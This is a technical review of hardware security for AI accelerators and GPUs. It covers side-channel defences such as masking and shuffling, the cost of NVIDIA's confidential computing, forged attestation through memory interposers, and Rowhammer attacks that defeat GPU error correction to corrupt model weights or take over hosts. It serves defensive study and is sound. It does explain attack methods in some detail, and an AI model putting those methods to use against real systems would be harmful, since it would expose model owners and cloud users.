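The group's 2024 paper, *A Secure Digital In-Memory Compute (IMC) Macro* (Ashok, Maji and colleagues), presents a chip that performs arithmetic inside the memory that holds the weights, which saves the energy of moving them. The chip combines masking with defences against probes on the memory bus. A lightweight cipher, ASCON, protects the weights in external memory, and the chip decrypts them in a masked circuit.

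In-memory chips perform so many operations at once that supplying fresh random bits to all of them would be impractical. The designers replaced the AND gates in the multipliers with XNOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs match. If the bits 1 and 0 represent +1 and −1, XNOR gives the correct product, because equal signs multiply to +1 and different signs to −1. XNOR can also be computed on each share separately, so it needs no fresh randomness. *Secure Digital In-Memory Compute for Machine Learning Applications* (Ashok, 2024) estimates the size of a masked multiplier at 6 basic gates with this method and 48 with the conventional one.

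The saving comes with a weaker mathematical guarantee. The design requires only "approximate uniformity" of the shares and is meant to provide "practical levels of security". Measurements on the chip therefore matter more than they would for a design with a complete proof.

The decryption key comes from tiny manufacturing differences between memory cells. When the chip resets a cell and lets it settle, the cell tends towards 0 or 1 depending on which side is slightly stronger. Some cells are evenly balanced and vary between readings, so the chip reads each one several times and takes the most common result. The chip has no error correction for bits that are still wrong. The manufacturer learns the key once, during the initial set-up, and so has to be trusted with it.

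The 14 nm chip occupies 1.06 mm², excluding its connection pads. At 0.55 volts and 80 MHz, a speed limited by the test equipment, the protected circuit performs 81.9 billion operations per second with 4-bit weights and 1-bit inputs. Its energy efficiency is 6.94 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 90.2 trillion for the unprotected version. The later journal article, *Digital In-Memory Compute for Machine Learning Applications With Input and Model Security*, reports 8.1 trillion for the protected chip.

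Ashok and colleagues compare their design with earlier test chips, including a 40 nm chip from 2023 that uses shuffling and extra circuits to even out its power draw. Each overhead below is relative to an unprotected version of the same design.

| Test chip | Energy per operation | Area for the same speed | Correlation attack | *t*-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked accelerator, 28 nm | 5.5 times | 2.3 times | Failed with over 2 million traces | Passed with over 2 million traces |
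| Shuffling accelerator, 40 nm | 1.8 times | 2.3 times | Failed with over 200 million traces | 55 million traces |
| In-memory chip, 14 nm | 13 times | 6.2 times | Failed with over 1 million traces | Passed with over 1 million traces |

The shuffling chip's *t*-test figure has no "greater than" sign in the original comparison, which suggests that the test detected leakage after 55 million traces. If so, the chip failed the leakage test but still resisted an attack with almost four times as many traces, which is possible because detecting leakage is much easier than using it to recover a secret.

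The chips can't be ranked by trace count, because they were measured under different conditions. Ashok and colleagues tested their chip with an unusually clear signal and expect it to resist attacks for much longer in normal use. Their comparison lists only correlation attacks and *t*-tests, so it gives little evidence about second-order attacks. It also leaves out attacks that train a neural network on traces from an identical chip.

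MIT News' *This tiny chip can safeguard user data* reports that an attack on an unprotected chip needed about 5,000 samples. It describes a device with the new chip as slightly more expensive and less energy-efficient. That may be true of a whole phone, but the accelerator itself uses 13 times as much energy per operation with 1-bit inputs. For the 8-bit inputs that many networks use, the published efficiency figures imply 16 times as much energy and 11 times as much area for the same speed.

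### Shuffling and the adaptive attacker

Shuffling is a lower-overhead alternative to masking. A neuron sums the products of its inputs and weights, and the total is the same in any order. The chip can therefore do the multiplications in a new random order on each run, so an attacker does not know which one produced which part of the trace.

Ganesan and colleagues argue that the attacker would have to account for every possible order. For a neuron with 64 weights, they calculate that this would take about 4 × 10^78 years at 1,000 traces per second. This greatly overstates the protection, because the attacker can average over the orders without knowing them. Each multiplication still happens at a given moment in one run out of 64, so its effect on the average shrinks by a factor of 64. The number of traces needed grows roughly with the square of this factor. An attack that took 100 traces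 with a fixed order would need about 410,000, or about seven minutes of recording at the same rate.

Shuffling the neurons as well makes the attack harder. Puškáč and colleagues cite an estimate of 47 million measurements for a network with three layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons. That would take about 13 hours at 1,000 measurements per second, if the device could run the network that fast. Shuffling can still be worthwhile, especially on a slow device or one that limits the number of runs.

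The attacker may also be able to recover the shuffled order. Earlier software defences used the Fisher–Yates algorithm, which goes through a list and swaps each item with a randomly chosen one. Ganesan and colleagues found that the calculation that selects the item leaks through the power draw. An attacker who recovers these choices can put the pieces of each trace back in their original order and continue the attack as if there were no shuffling.

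Ganesan and colleagues' solution, BlackJack, moves the shuffling into a dedicated circuit in the processor. It adds 2.46% to the area of a small Arm chip, 3.28% to its power and 0.56% to its running time. A circuit cannot be added to existing chips, so Puškáč and colleagues masked the random choices in software and removed the division that leaked. Their version took 4% longer than ordinary shuffling for a layer with 100 neurons and 0.49% longer for one with 1,000. With these changes, a correlation attack on a small network running on an Arm microcontroller failed.

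The repaired algorithm removes the known leak but may have others. Its replacement for division subtracts a number only when an intermediate result is large enough, so the software would also have to hide whether each subtraction takes place. *Double Strike* (2026) describes an attack that breaks another group of defences, which use approximate calculations. This history supports Oesch and colleagues' advice to test each defence against an adaptive attacker, who knows how it works and targets its weakest part. They add that masking and shuffling have to cover activation functions and memory transfers as well as multiplications.

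### Reconfigurable defences for language models

A chip's defences are hard to change after manufacture, even when researchers find a new attack. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (Das, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a small block of reconfigurable logic to chips that run language models on local devices. The fixed part of the chip would do most of the arithmetic, while the reconfigurable part could receive new defences through secure updates.

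This block could switch between circuits that do the same calculation but have different power patterns. It could also mask sensitive data, generate electrical noise, or shuffle operations. Das and colleagues rate the security of these methods as high and their overhead as medium, but they have not built a prototype or measured any leakage.

A small reconfigurable block cannot mask multiplications done in the fixed part of the chip, and moving them into the block would lose much of the fixed circuits' speed. Noise can cover the whole chip, but an attacker can average much of it out with more traces. The reconfigurable block also has to accept only trusted designs. Lomet and colleagues measured power with a sensor made from ordinary FPGA logic, so an attacker who could load a design into the block might be able to do the same.

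Updates would still be valuable for defences that depend on a schedule or a shuffling algorithm. A useful first experiment would be to manufacture a small version of such a defence, find a leak, and test whether an update removes it.

### What silicon adds

Engineers can look for some leaks before manufacture. *SPARC* (2026) describes a tool that simulates a processor's power draw from its design and traces each leak to particular signals and software functions. The tool found that one processor leaked the key of a masked version of AES because the way the processor handled instructions broke the assumptions behind the masking. Testing AES on this processor took less than 25 minutes, so engineers could repeat the test after each design change.

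A simulation includes only the physical effects in its model. Measurements on a fabricated chip also include interference between neighbouring wires, small timing differences and the effects of the power supply. The in-memory chip's key also calls for physical testing, because it depends on random differences between real memory cells. To find out how reliably a chip reproduces its key, engineers have to measure several chips at different temperatures and voltages, and again as they age.

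Researchers can also use fabricated chips to test how a defence responds to deliberate faults. Lee and colleagues describe an accelerator with a small encryption circuit that repeatedly encrypts and decrypts a known value. A wrong result suggests that someone has disturbed the chip. The circuit added 5.9% to the area and detected all 3 million clock glitches and 100,000 electromagnetic glitches in the tests. It would miss a precisely aimed fault that affected the accelerator but not the circuit itself.

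### From edge chips to GPUs

Results from these test chips are weak evidence about a large GPU, partly because the GPU's parallel work already hides some of the leakage. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) puts the theoretical limit for this type of attack at about 15 parallel multipliers, with masking mainly useful below that number. Even the smallest NVDLA configuration has 32. Larger chips may still be vulnerable, because an attacker who can choose the inputs may be able to keep most of the multipliers inactive, and a small electromagnetic probe may pick up one part of the chip more strongly than the rest.

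The overheads would also be hard to accept. If protection multiplied all of a B200's energy use by 5.5, the GPU would draw 6,600 watts instead of 1,200. The real increase might be smaller, because a GPU also uses energy for memory and communication. But the masked accelerator had a 5.5-fold overhead when using power-of-two weights and small medical models, while GPUs often use floating-point numbers, which are harder to mask. Lee and colleagues warn against expecting the overheads or optimisations of small designs to carry over directly.

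GPUs may need a different defence, because a model's structure is easier to recover than its weights. Some power measurements are available through monitoring software, without physical access. Masking hides the values in a calculation, but a large layer still takes longer than a small one. Hiding that difference would require dummy work or a fixed schedule, neither of which was tested on the MIT chips.

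## Commercial confidential computing: measured cost and attacks on attestation

NVIDIA sells data-centre GPUs with a built-in hardware defence called confidential computing, so researchers can measure it on full-size chips running current language models. The feature extends a protected virtual machine to include the GPU. Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP isolates the virtual machine from the rest of the server, and the GPU protects the data it receives. NVIDIA introduced the feature with its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and extended it with Blackwell (which includes the B200 and B300).

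### From power-on to the first program

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, outline the set-up in a white paper for NVIDIA. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed many of the missing details on an H100 by modifying NVIDIA's open-source driver and recording its messages to the GPU. The two accounts give this sequence:

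1. The server's operator switches on the confidential mode and resets the GPU.
2. A small security processor inside the GPU starts from code that nobody can change. It checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. Some boards have a separate root-of-trust chip that repeats part of this check.
3. The GPU closes most of its control registers to the host, along with a large area of its memory called the compute protected region.
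4. The driver in the protected virtual machine and the GPU carry out a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which gives both sides the same secret without sending it over the bus. On an H100 they derive 44 keys from it, so that different engines and directions of transfer use different keys.
5. The GPU signs a report with 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. The customer's software compares them with NVIDIA's list of approved values and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates. The processor produces its own attestation for the virtual machine.
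6. If the checks succeed, the customer's programs can run. Afterwards the GPU deletes the keys and wipes its memory.

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver sends encrypted data to the GPU through a bounce buffer, as ccAI's Adaptor does. Here the GPU itself checks the data and decrypts it into the protected region, so no plaintext travels between the processor and the GPU. Both ends count the messages, and the receiver decrypts with its own count, so an old message sent again fails the check.

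### Hopper, Blackwell and the contents of GPU memory

The two generations differ mainly in how they protect traffic between GPUs.

| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Data in GPU memory | Plaintext behind access controls | Plaintext behind access controls |
| NVLink traffic when one customer has several GPUs | Plaintext | Encrypted |
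| GPUs per protected virtual machine | One, or all eight in a server | One, two, four or eight |

NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted in Hopper's eight-GPU mode to improve performance. That mode assigns all the GPUs and the switches between them to one customer, which keeps other customers off the links but does not stop someone from probing them. Blackwell has circuits for encrypting NVLink, but NVIDIA's release notes for driver version 580 still listed only single-GPU operation for Blackwell.

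Published accounts differ on whether data in GPU memory is encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a study by the company Confidential.ai, says in its introduction that it is, but the study's list of what NVIDIA encrypts contains only PCIe transfers, commands and NVLink traffic. NVIDIA's white paper may have added to the confusion. One sentence mentions keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but elsewhere the paper describes encryption only for data entering or leaving the GPU.

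*CloakLM* (2026) states that both generations keep weights as plaintext in high-bandwidth memory, with access controls restricting who can read them. It says this is for speed, because the GPU reads the weights every time it runs the model. This explanation is probably correct, and it fits the earlier estimate that matching an H100's memory bandwidth would take about 200 fast AES engines.

Plaintext is less of a risk in memory that shares a package with the processor. Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to probe the connections could easily destroy the chip. But the confidential mode also works on the RTX PRO 6000, whose GDDR7 memory is in separate chips on the circuit board. If those chips also hold plaintext, they would be a much easier target than a B200's memory for an attacker who has the hardware.

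### Link encryption and trusted device assignment

Two standards could replace the bounce buffer. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts and authenticates PCIe packets in hardware as they cross the link. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a device joins a protected virtual machine. Intel calls its processor support for these standards TDX Connect, and AMD calls its version SEV-TIO.

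Under TDISP, the device first proves its identity and firmware version using SPDM, the protocol NVIDIA already uses for its key exchange. Trusted software or firmware on the processor checks this evidence and passes it to the virtual machine, which decides whether to accept the device. An accepted device can read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. Its packets carry a mark identifying them as trusted, and the processor's IOMMU checks which memory they may access.

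This would save the driver from encrypting every transfer in software and make programmers less likely to forget to encrypt something. But the processor, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support the standards, and software support has been slow to arrive. Gu and colleagues report that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still relied entirely on bounce buffers and that Linux gained its first support for link encryption in February 2026. In June 2026 Confidential.ai said the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for its B200 system.

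### Throughput and latency

NVIDIA and two companies that work on confidential AI have each measured the performance overhead of confidential mode on Blackwell by comparing runs with the mode on and off. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* and Phala's *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) each cover a B300 system.

| Study and hardware | Model | Workload | Throughput loss |
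|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, B300 system | Qwen3.5-397B | 4–256 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in and out | 2.0–7.5% |
| NVIDIA, B300 system | Qwen3.5-397B | 4–256 requests, 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out | 1.0–3.6% |
| Confidential.ai, eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests, 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | About 3% |
| Confidential.ai, four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | Same as above | 1.5% |
| Confidential.ai, one B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 16–64 requests | 34–39% |
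| Confidential.ai, one B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1–32 requests, 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | Too small to measure |
| Yin and Wang, one B300, default settings | Qwen3.6-27B | 128 requests | 21% |
| Yin and Wang, one B300, one setting changed | Qwen3.6-27B | 128 requests | 9% |

NVIDIA's headline figure is 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 settings in its table reached that, and the average was about 96%. NVIDIA says it also measured the delay before the first word of output, but the table doesn't include it.

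That delay can grow considerably. Confidential.ai found that, with standard software and 64 simultaneous requests, the wait for the first token from Qwen3-8B rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds, and the time for each later token rose from 5.5 to 8.3 milliseconds. Yin and Wang tested a smaller model that had to reload saved conversations from the server's memory, and its first token took 935 milliseconds instead of 405.

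The results for modified software are encouraging but less certain than they look, because Confidential.ai measured its largest loss and its near-zero loss on different models. Yin and Wang ran most of their tests only once before losing access to the hardware. In each of two sessions, Confidential.ai ran its main eight-GPU comparison five times with confidential computing on and five times with it off, and measured losses of 2.8% and 3.6%. An earlier, uncontrolled run had shown a 16% loss on a workload where the real loss was 2%, because previous programs had left the GPU in an abnormal state. Large effects in both studies are believable, but differences of one or two percentage points between the studies mean little.

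### Why transfers cost more than arithmetic

In one study, confidential mode slowed large matrix multiplication on a B300 by only 0.2% but cut the transfer rate from the processor to the GPU from 55.5 to 11.3 GB/s. Yin and Wang measured almost the same drop on an H200. The newer B300 computes much faster but receives protected data at about the same rate, so the relative slowdown is greater on faster chips.

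Yin and Wang traced most of one slowdown to the serving software vLLM repeatedly allocating a little memory and copying a few values to the GPU while generating text. Each of these operations took 1,389 microseconds instead of 32, and the 1,138 operations together accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds of slowdown.

Encryption explains only part of this. When Yin and Wang switched off all of the processor's AES instructions, two-way transfer speed fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s. Switching off just the widest and fastest versions reduced speed by 3.4%. Transfers within one program are limited more by having to take turns on a small number of secure channels, and each has a fixed set-up overhead.

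Serving software normally hides transfer time by overlapping work, preparing the next step while the last result is still being copied. In confidential mode, the processor has to wait for the copy to finish. When Yin and Wang turned the overlap off, throughput in confidential mode rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. An unprotected GPU reached 4,522 with the overlap and 4,153 without it. The remaining loss is therefore 9% compared with the best unprotected setting, and 1% compared with an unprotected GPU that also has the overlap off.

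Protection also adds a fixed delay each time the processor launches an operation on the GPU. Confidential.ai measured this delay at about 12 microseconds. A program can avoid most of these launches by recording a sequence of operations, called a CUDA graph, and starting it with one command. In a synthetic test with 181 operations per step, protection made the program 2.4 times slower without a graph and 4% slower with one. The test without a graph slowed by 3.7 milliseconds, but 181 launches at 12 microseconds each would add only 2.2 milliseconds, so the launch delay leaves a substantial part of the slowdown unexplained.

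With several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds overhead that software can't remove. Confidential.ai measured 11% to 18% less bandwidth for direct transfers, and a short message took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. A reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* promised encryption at nearly full speed. The effect on a model depends on how much its GPUs communicate. They exchange a lot of data while reading a prompt and much less for each token of the answer, so the performance loss on eight B200s fell from 14% for answers of 256 tokens to about 1% for 2,048. GPUs exchange data constantly during training, and each step took 11% to 13% longer in the standard 16-bit number format.

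A simulator that counts only memory traffic would have missed most of these overheads, because they come from drivers, scheduling and how programs divide their work. Some are also easy to fix once found. GPT-OSS-120B took 287 seconds to load onto a protected B300 with the default software, and 8.4 seconds after Yin and Wang spread the transfers across several program contexts prepared in advance.

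### The switches that attestation does not cover

On a B300 server, GPUs exchange data through NVLink switches. Fabric Manager, a program on the host, divides the eight GPUs into groups and sets the switches' routes before a customer's virtual machine starts. Yin and Wang ran two protected virtual machines on separate pairs of GPUs and confirmed that each could see only its own pair. One pair exchanged data at 510 GB/s.

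The customer can verify the processor, the GPUs and the reported health of the links, but Yin and Wang found no way to verify which version of Fabric Manager was running, how the operator had configured it, or which routes it had given the switches. NVIDIA says attestation for Hopper's eight-GPU mode measures the switches as well as the GPUs, so this gap comes with Blackwell's more flexible sharing.

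Blackwell encrypts the traffic, so a wrong route should deliver only ciphertext to another customer. A hostile operator might still interrupt the work or learn when the GPUs communicate. Yin and Wang isolated two tenants in normal operation but did not attack the routing, so their test does not show whether the isolation holds against a hostile operator. They suggest running Fabric Manager in its own attested virtual machine and signing the routes.

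NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the company's next-generation system, Vera Rubin NVL72, as a single security domain with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, so customers would need evidence about the connections across a whole rack.

### TEE.fail and forged attestations

The GPU's protection depends on the processor's, because the virtual machine handles the customer's data first. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on servers that use TDX or SEV-SNP. They placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and its DDR5 memory and recorded the traffic. The equipment cost less than $1,000.

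The processors encrypt this memory without version numbers, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't decrypt a block directly, but can see when a value recurs and compare its ciphertext with that of known values. The researchers watched the processor's signing software in this way and recovered a private key that an Intel server uses for attestation.

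Anyone who holds such a key can sign a false statement that a machine is running approved software under TDX. TEE.fail did not have to extract the GPU's signing key, and did not do so, because the GPU's attestation was not bound to a particular protected virtual machine. An attacker could therefore present a genuine statement from one GPU alongside the forged statement for a different machine. A customer who checked both signatures would find them valid and might then send a model to a system with no protection.

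Two attacks on older DDR4 memory had appeared a few weeks earlier. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, also recorded traffic passively and extracted an attestation key from Intel's SGX. Battering RAM, from a group led by researchers at KU Leuven, used an interposer costing about $50 that could redirect memory accesses after the server had started. It let attackers replace new data with old ciphertext on both Intel and AMD systems. The original SGX kept version numbers and a hash tree that would have detected this, but later server versions dropped them to protect much more memory.

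### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail by saying that such physical attacks fall outside their threat models. This is consistent with what they had promised, and it is difficult to open a server and install an interposer unnoticed in a well-guarded data centre. NVIDIA's documents are less clear. The white paper, published two months before TEE.fail, excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" but says the confidential mode should stop interposers on PCIe and DDR memory from leaking data. A reader could reasonably have expected this to cover a $1,000 interposer.

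The main argument against the vendors' reply is that the attacker may own the machine. Customers pay for confidential computing partly so that they don't have to trust the owner, who can open the server at any time. The attack also needs to succeed only once, because a stolen signing key works without the interposer until the vendor discovers the theft and revokes the key. The key may also work for statements about other machines, so a physical attack on one server could undermine trust in many.

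By July 2026 NVIDIA's attestation service was checking the GPU's report together with the processor's measurements, according to the company's post on B300 performance. The company does not say in the post whether the two are cryptographically bound. Binding them would prevent an attacker from using a report from an unrelated GPU. But an attacker with the processor's signing key could still defeat the check by setting up an unprotected machine with a real GPU and signing a matching processor report for it.

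Trusted device assignment would not solve this problem either, because it protects the route to the GPU and leaves the processor's memory encryption unchanged. A complete fix would need encryption that changes with every write, which would add the extra memory traffic measured in the simulator studies. Until then, customers have to rely on locks, cameras and the operator's honesty against attacks that the cryptography does not stop.

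### Changing the weights beneath the model

An attacker with access to the hardware can do more than steal a model. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated how an attacker could change a model's behaviour by tampering with the system underneath it. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the work as a partnership with NVIDIA.

*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that the attackers altered model weights remotely. In one case, the change raised a model's estimated probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, a model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said the attack took less than a minute, gave users no sign of it, and could also work on other companies' hardware. Two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the findings.

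NVIDIA responded that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protection blocks this route. That is plausible for confidential mode. Gu and colleagues explain that in ordinary mode, an administrator on the host can read and change the GPU's registers and memory, while confidential mode blocks the host from accessing the protected region. 何 does not report whether confidential mode was on.

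The demonstration is therefore good evidence that altered weights can produce targeted, believable errors, but weak evidence about NVIDIA's defence. Repeating the attack with confidential mode off and then on would settle much of the disagreement. Attestation alone might not catch altered weights, because it measures firmware and settings at the start, and an attacker could alter the weights later. The customer would also need to check the weights after loading them and while the model was in use.

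### The parts outsiders cannot inspect

Commercial use has shown that the confidential mode works with ordinary programs and current models, and it has exposed faults that a small prototype would probably miss. Yin and Wang, for example, found that Fabric Manager could keep out-of-date information about a group of GPUs and cause errors when the next virtual machine started. Normal operation for many customers is much weaker evidence that the mode resists attack, because a forged attestation looks valid and a customer might never learn of a theft.

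Gu and colleagues tried to read every position in the H100's 16 MB register area, about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 positions (0.02%) did. This confirms that the firewall hides nearly all the registers, but NVIDIA does not publish what the remaining ones do, so outsiders can't tell whether leaving them open is safe.

Gu and colleagues also found that some information was not encrypted. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's management processor but leaves the queue's headers and position markers readable. A hostile host could follow the activity, and might be able to reorder commands or make the GPU skip or repeat some. It could also infer something about the size of larger transfers from how long they took. When the driver asked the GPU to erase memory, the host could tamper with the completion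 signal but could not alter the signed command. They reported these findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the queue information as well.

Gu and colleagues could not determine how well the most valuable data, model weights and user data, was protected, because a closed part of NVIDIA's CUDA software controls its transfer. They could observe only the keys that software requested and its calls to an encryption library. The confidential mode also disables performance counters and hardware debugging, which is sensible protection against side channels but removes tools that a tester would use. The team also could not establish which security processor inside the H100 handles attestation, since NVIDIA named one in a talk and a different one in its patents.

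## Attacks on commercial graphics memory: testing error correction against Rowhammer

An attacker may be able to change a model's weights without controlling the host. With Rowhammer, an ordinary program flips bits in memory it has no permission to write to. The main defence on NVIDIA's workstation GPUs is ECC, extra stored bits that let the GPU repair or detect some of these flips. Researchers have tested ECC on products in use and defeated it in 2026.

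### Charge, rows and refreshes

DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. To read a cell, the chip has to activate its whole row, which slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. Charge also leaks away by itself, so the chip refreshes every row at regular intervals, about every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory of many workstation GPUs. If a program activates a row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. On NVIDIA's RTX A6000, the most sensitive bit that researchers measured flipped after about 12,300 activations.

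Memory makers responded to Rowhammer with Target Row Refresh (TRR). The chip detects rows that programs activate unusually often and refreshes their neighbours before any bits flip. However, TRR can track only a few rows at a time, and attackers have repeatedly bypassed it.

### Correcting one flip and detecting two

ECC deals with the flips that TRR fails to prevent. A common type corrects one flipped bit and detects two. The extended Hamming code, which protects four bits of data with four check bits, is a small example.

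Number the eight bits from 1 to 8. Bits 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data. Bits 1, 2 and 4 each make the number of 1s even in one group:

- Group 1 contains bits 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Group 2 contains bits 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Group 4 contains bits 4, 5, 6 and 7.

Bit 8 makes the number of 1s in the whole word even. The data 1011 is therefore stored as 01100110.

When the chip reads the word, it checks each group and adds up the numbers of the groups that fail. If a single bit has flipped, the sum gives its position. For instance, bit 5 belongs to groups 1 and 4, so if it flips, those two groups fail and the sum is 5.

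| Flipped bits | Word read | Groups that fail | Total number of 1s | Response | Data returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 01100110 | None | Even | Accept | 1011 |
| 5 | 01101110 | 1 and 4 | Odd | Flip bit 5 back | 1011 |
| 3 and 5 | 01001110 | 2 and 4 | Even | Report an error | None |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 11001110 | 1, 2 and 4 | Odd | Flip bit 7 | 0110 |

With two flips, some groups fail but the total is even, so the chip detects an error. It can't locate the flipped bits, because flipping bits 2 and 4 would make the same groups fail. Three flips make the total odd again, as one flip would, so the chip "repairs" bit 7, which was correct, and returns the wrong data without reporting an error.

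NVIDIA does not publish the error-correcting code its GPUs use. From tests on an A6000, researchers inferred that one check byte protects each 16 bytes of data, correcting any single bit flip and detecting any two. This can't be exactly right, because eight check bits can provide that protection for at most 120 bits of data, and 16 bytes is 128 bits. Either the real code has a different layout or it fails to detect some double flips.

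### GPUHammer and the advice to enable ECC

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card, the A6000. With error correction (ECC) off, the attack flipped eight bits across four of the card's memory banks, which are sections of each memory chip.

A single bit flip could ruin a model. The team attacked five image-recognition networks with 16-bit floating-point weights. Five bits of each weight hold the exponent, and changing the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. In the most damaging of 50 attempts, one such flip reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.02%. Flips in less important bits changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

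Lin and colleagues recommended ECC, which would correct isolated flips like these. They found that it slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%, but left attacks on GPUs with ECC enabled to future work. In its July 2025 security notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), NVIDIA wrote that the researchers "showed that enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem". That claim is much broader than what the researchers had given a good argument for, which was that ECC would stop their own attack.

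### From damaged models to control of the host

In 2026 three more attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, used bit flips in the GPU's page tables, which record the physical memory each program may use. A flip in the right entry can give a program access to someone else's memory.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this to read and write all of an A6000's memory. They copied secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library and weights from a language model. They also changed one instruction in NVIDIA's matrix-arithmetic library, which reduced the accuracy of models from as much as 80% to zero. This attack left the models' weights intact, so checking them would not have revealed it.

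All three attacks could also take over the host computer. GDDRHammer and GeForge needed the host's IOMMU to be off. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* reports that this is the default BIOS setting. GPUBreach worked with the IOMMU on, because it corrupted data that the GPU was allowed to write and the driver trusted.

The attacks still required ECC to be off. This was realistic, since Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers renting out A6000 or A4000 GPUs with ECC disabled by default.

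### GPUThor

Lin, Qu and colleagues (*GPUThor*, 2026) produced far more bit flips by activating the rows beside their target more intensively while still evading TRR. They tested four NVIDIA Ampere workstation GPUs with ECC off, spending 24 hours on each of four memory banks per card.

| GPU | Flips in four banks | Flips per GB | 16-byte blocks with two flips | 16-byte blocks with three flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
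| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

The earlier attacks caused between 16 and 758 flips per GB on the A6000. ECC would be unable to correct GPUThor's 387 double flips, and its two triple flips could appear to have been corrected when they had not.

The team then repeated the attack with ECC on, but only on the A6000 in their own laboratory, because the cloud provider did not let them enable ECC on the other cards. Four banks produced 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not correct, about one per hour. In August, The Hacker News reported a lower rate of one every two hours, based on 11 errors in a single bank.

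Each of these errors stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset it. Lin and colleagues estimate that an attacker could keep a cloud server out of service for about 5.5 hours a day this way. After nine errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card reported a fault that made it eligible for replacement.

The A6000 also had one silent error. Three bits flipped in the same block, and the GPU changed a fourth and counted the result as a successful correction, as the small Hamming code does. The researchers used this error to take full control of the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

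Attackers could exploit even detected errors, because the GPU let programs keep running and using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error. With the IOMMU off, the attack needed less than one millisecond of that time to take over the host.

ECC still made the attack considerably harder. A takeover took about a minute on any of the four cards with ECC off. With ECC on, the researchers spent four days finding suitable bits, and the final stage then took less than two minutes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported takeovers with ECC on for all four cards, but the researchers demonstrated one only on the A6000.

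### Flip rates and the limits of ECC

A simple calculation shows why success against GPUHammer was such weak evidence for ECC. If *N* flips land at random among *M* blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is about:

*N*² / 2*M*

The four banks tested on the A5000 contain about 16.8 million 16-byte blocks. With 94,389 flips, the formula predicts 266 double flips, and the researchers found 306. For the A6000, it predicts 49, and they found 53. Random scatter therefore explains most of the double flips, and an attacker can produce them just by causing more flips overall.

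At GPUHammer's rate of 16 flips per GB, the chance of a double flip anywhere on the 48 GB card would have been about 1 in 11,000. GPUThor produced about 7,000 times as many flips on the same model of GPU, which makes double flips about 50 million times as common. ECC had worked because flips were rare, but the memory did not guarantee that they would stay rare.

Attacks on ordinary computer memory also gave good reason to expect stronger attacks on GPUs. Researchers had defeated this kind of ECC on servers with DDR3 memory in 2019 and later on DDR4, and an attack called Blacksmith had reached 550,000 bit flips per GB on DDR4 in 2022. NVIDIA's advice in 2025 nevertheless relied on the weakness of the only attack then published on its GPUs.

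Testing a defence only against known attacks can therefore make it look safer than it is. It would have been more useful to state how many bit flips per GB the ECC could withstand, then compare this with the highest rate on any similar memory. Engineers could also have inserted double and triple errors themselves, without waiting for an attack that caused them. That might have exposed the 10-millisecond delay before GPUThor did.

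### HBM, GDDR7 and other cards

The attack has been demonstrated only on GDDR6 workstation cards. Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on several other cards and found no bit flips. These included the A10 and a laptop RTX 3080 (both Ampere GPUs with GDDR6), newer GDDR6 cards, the RTX 4090 (GDDR6X) and the A30 (HBM2).

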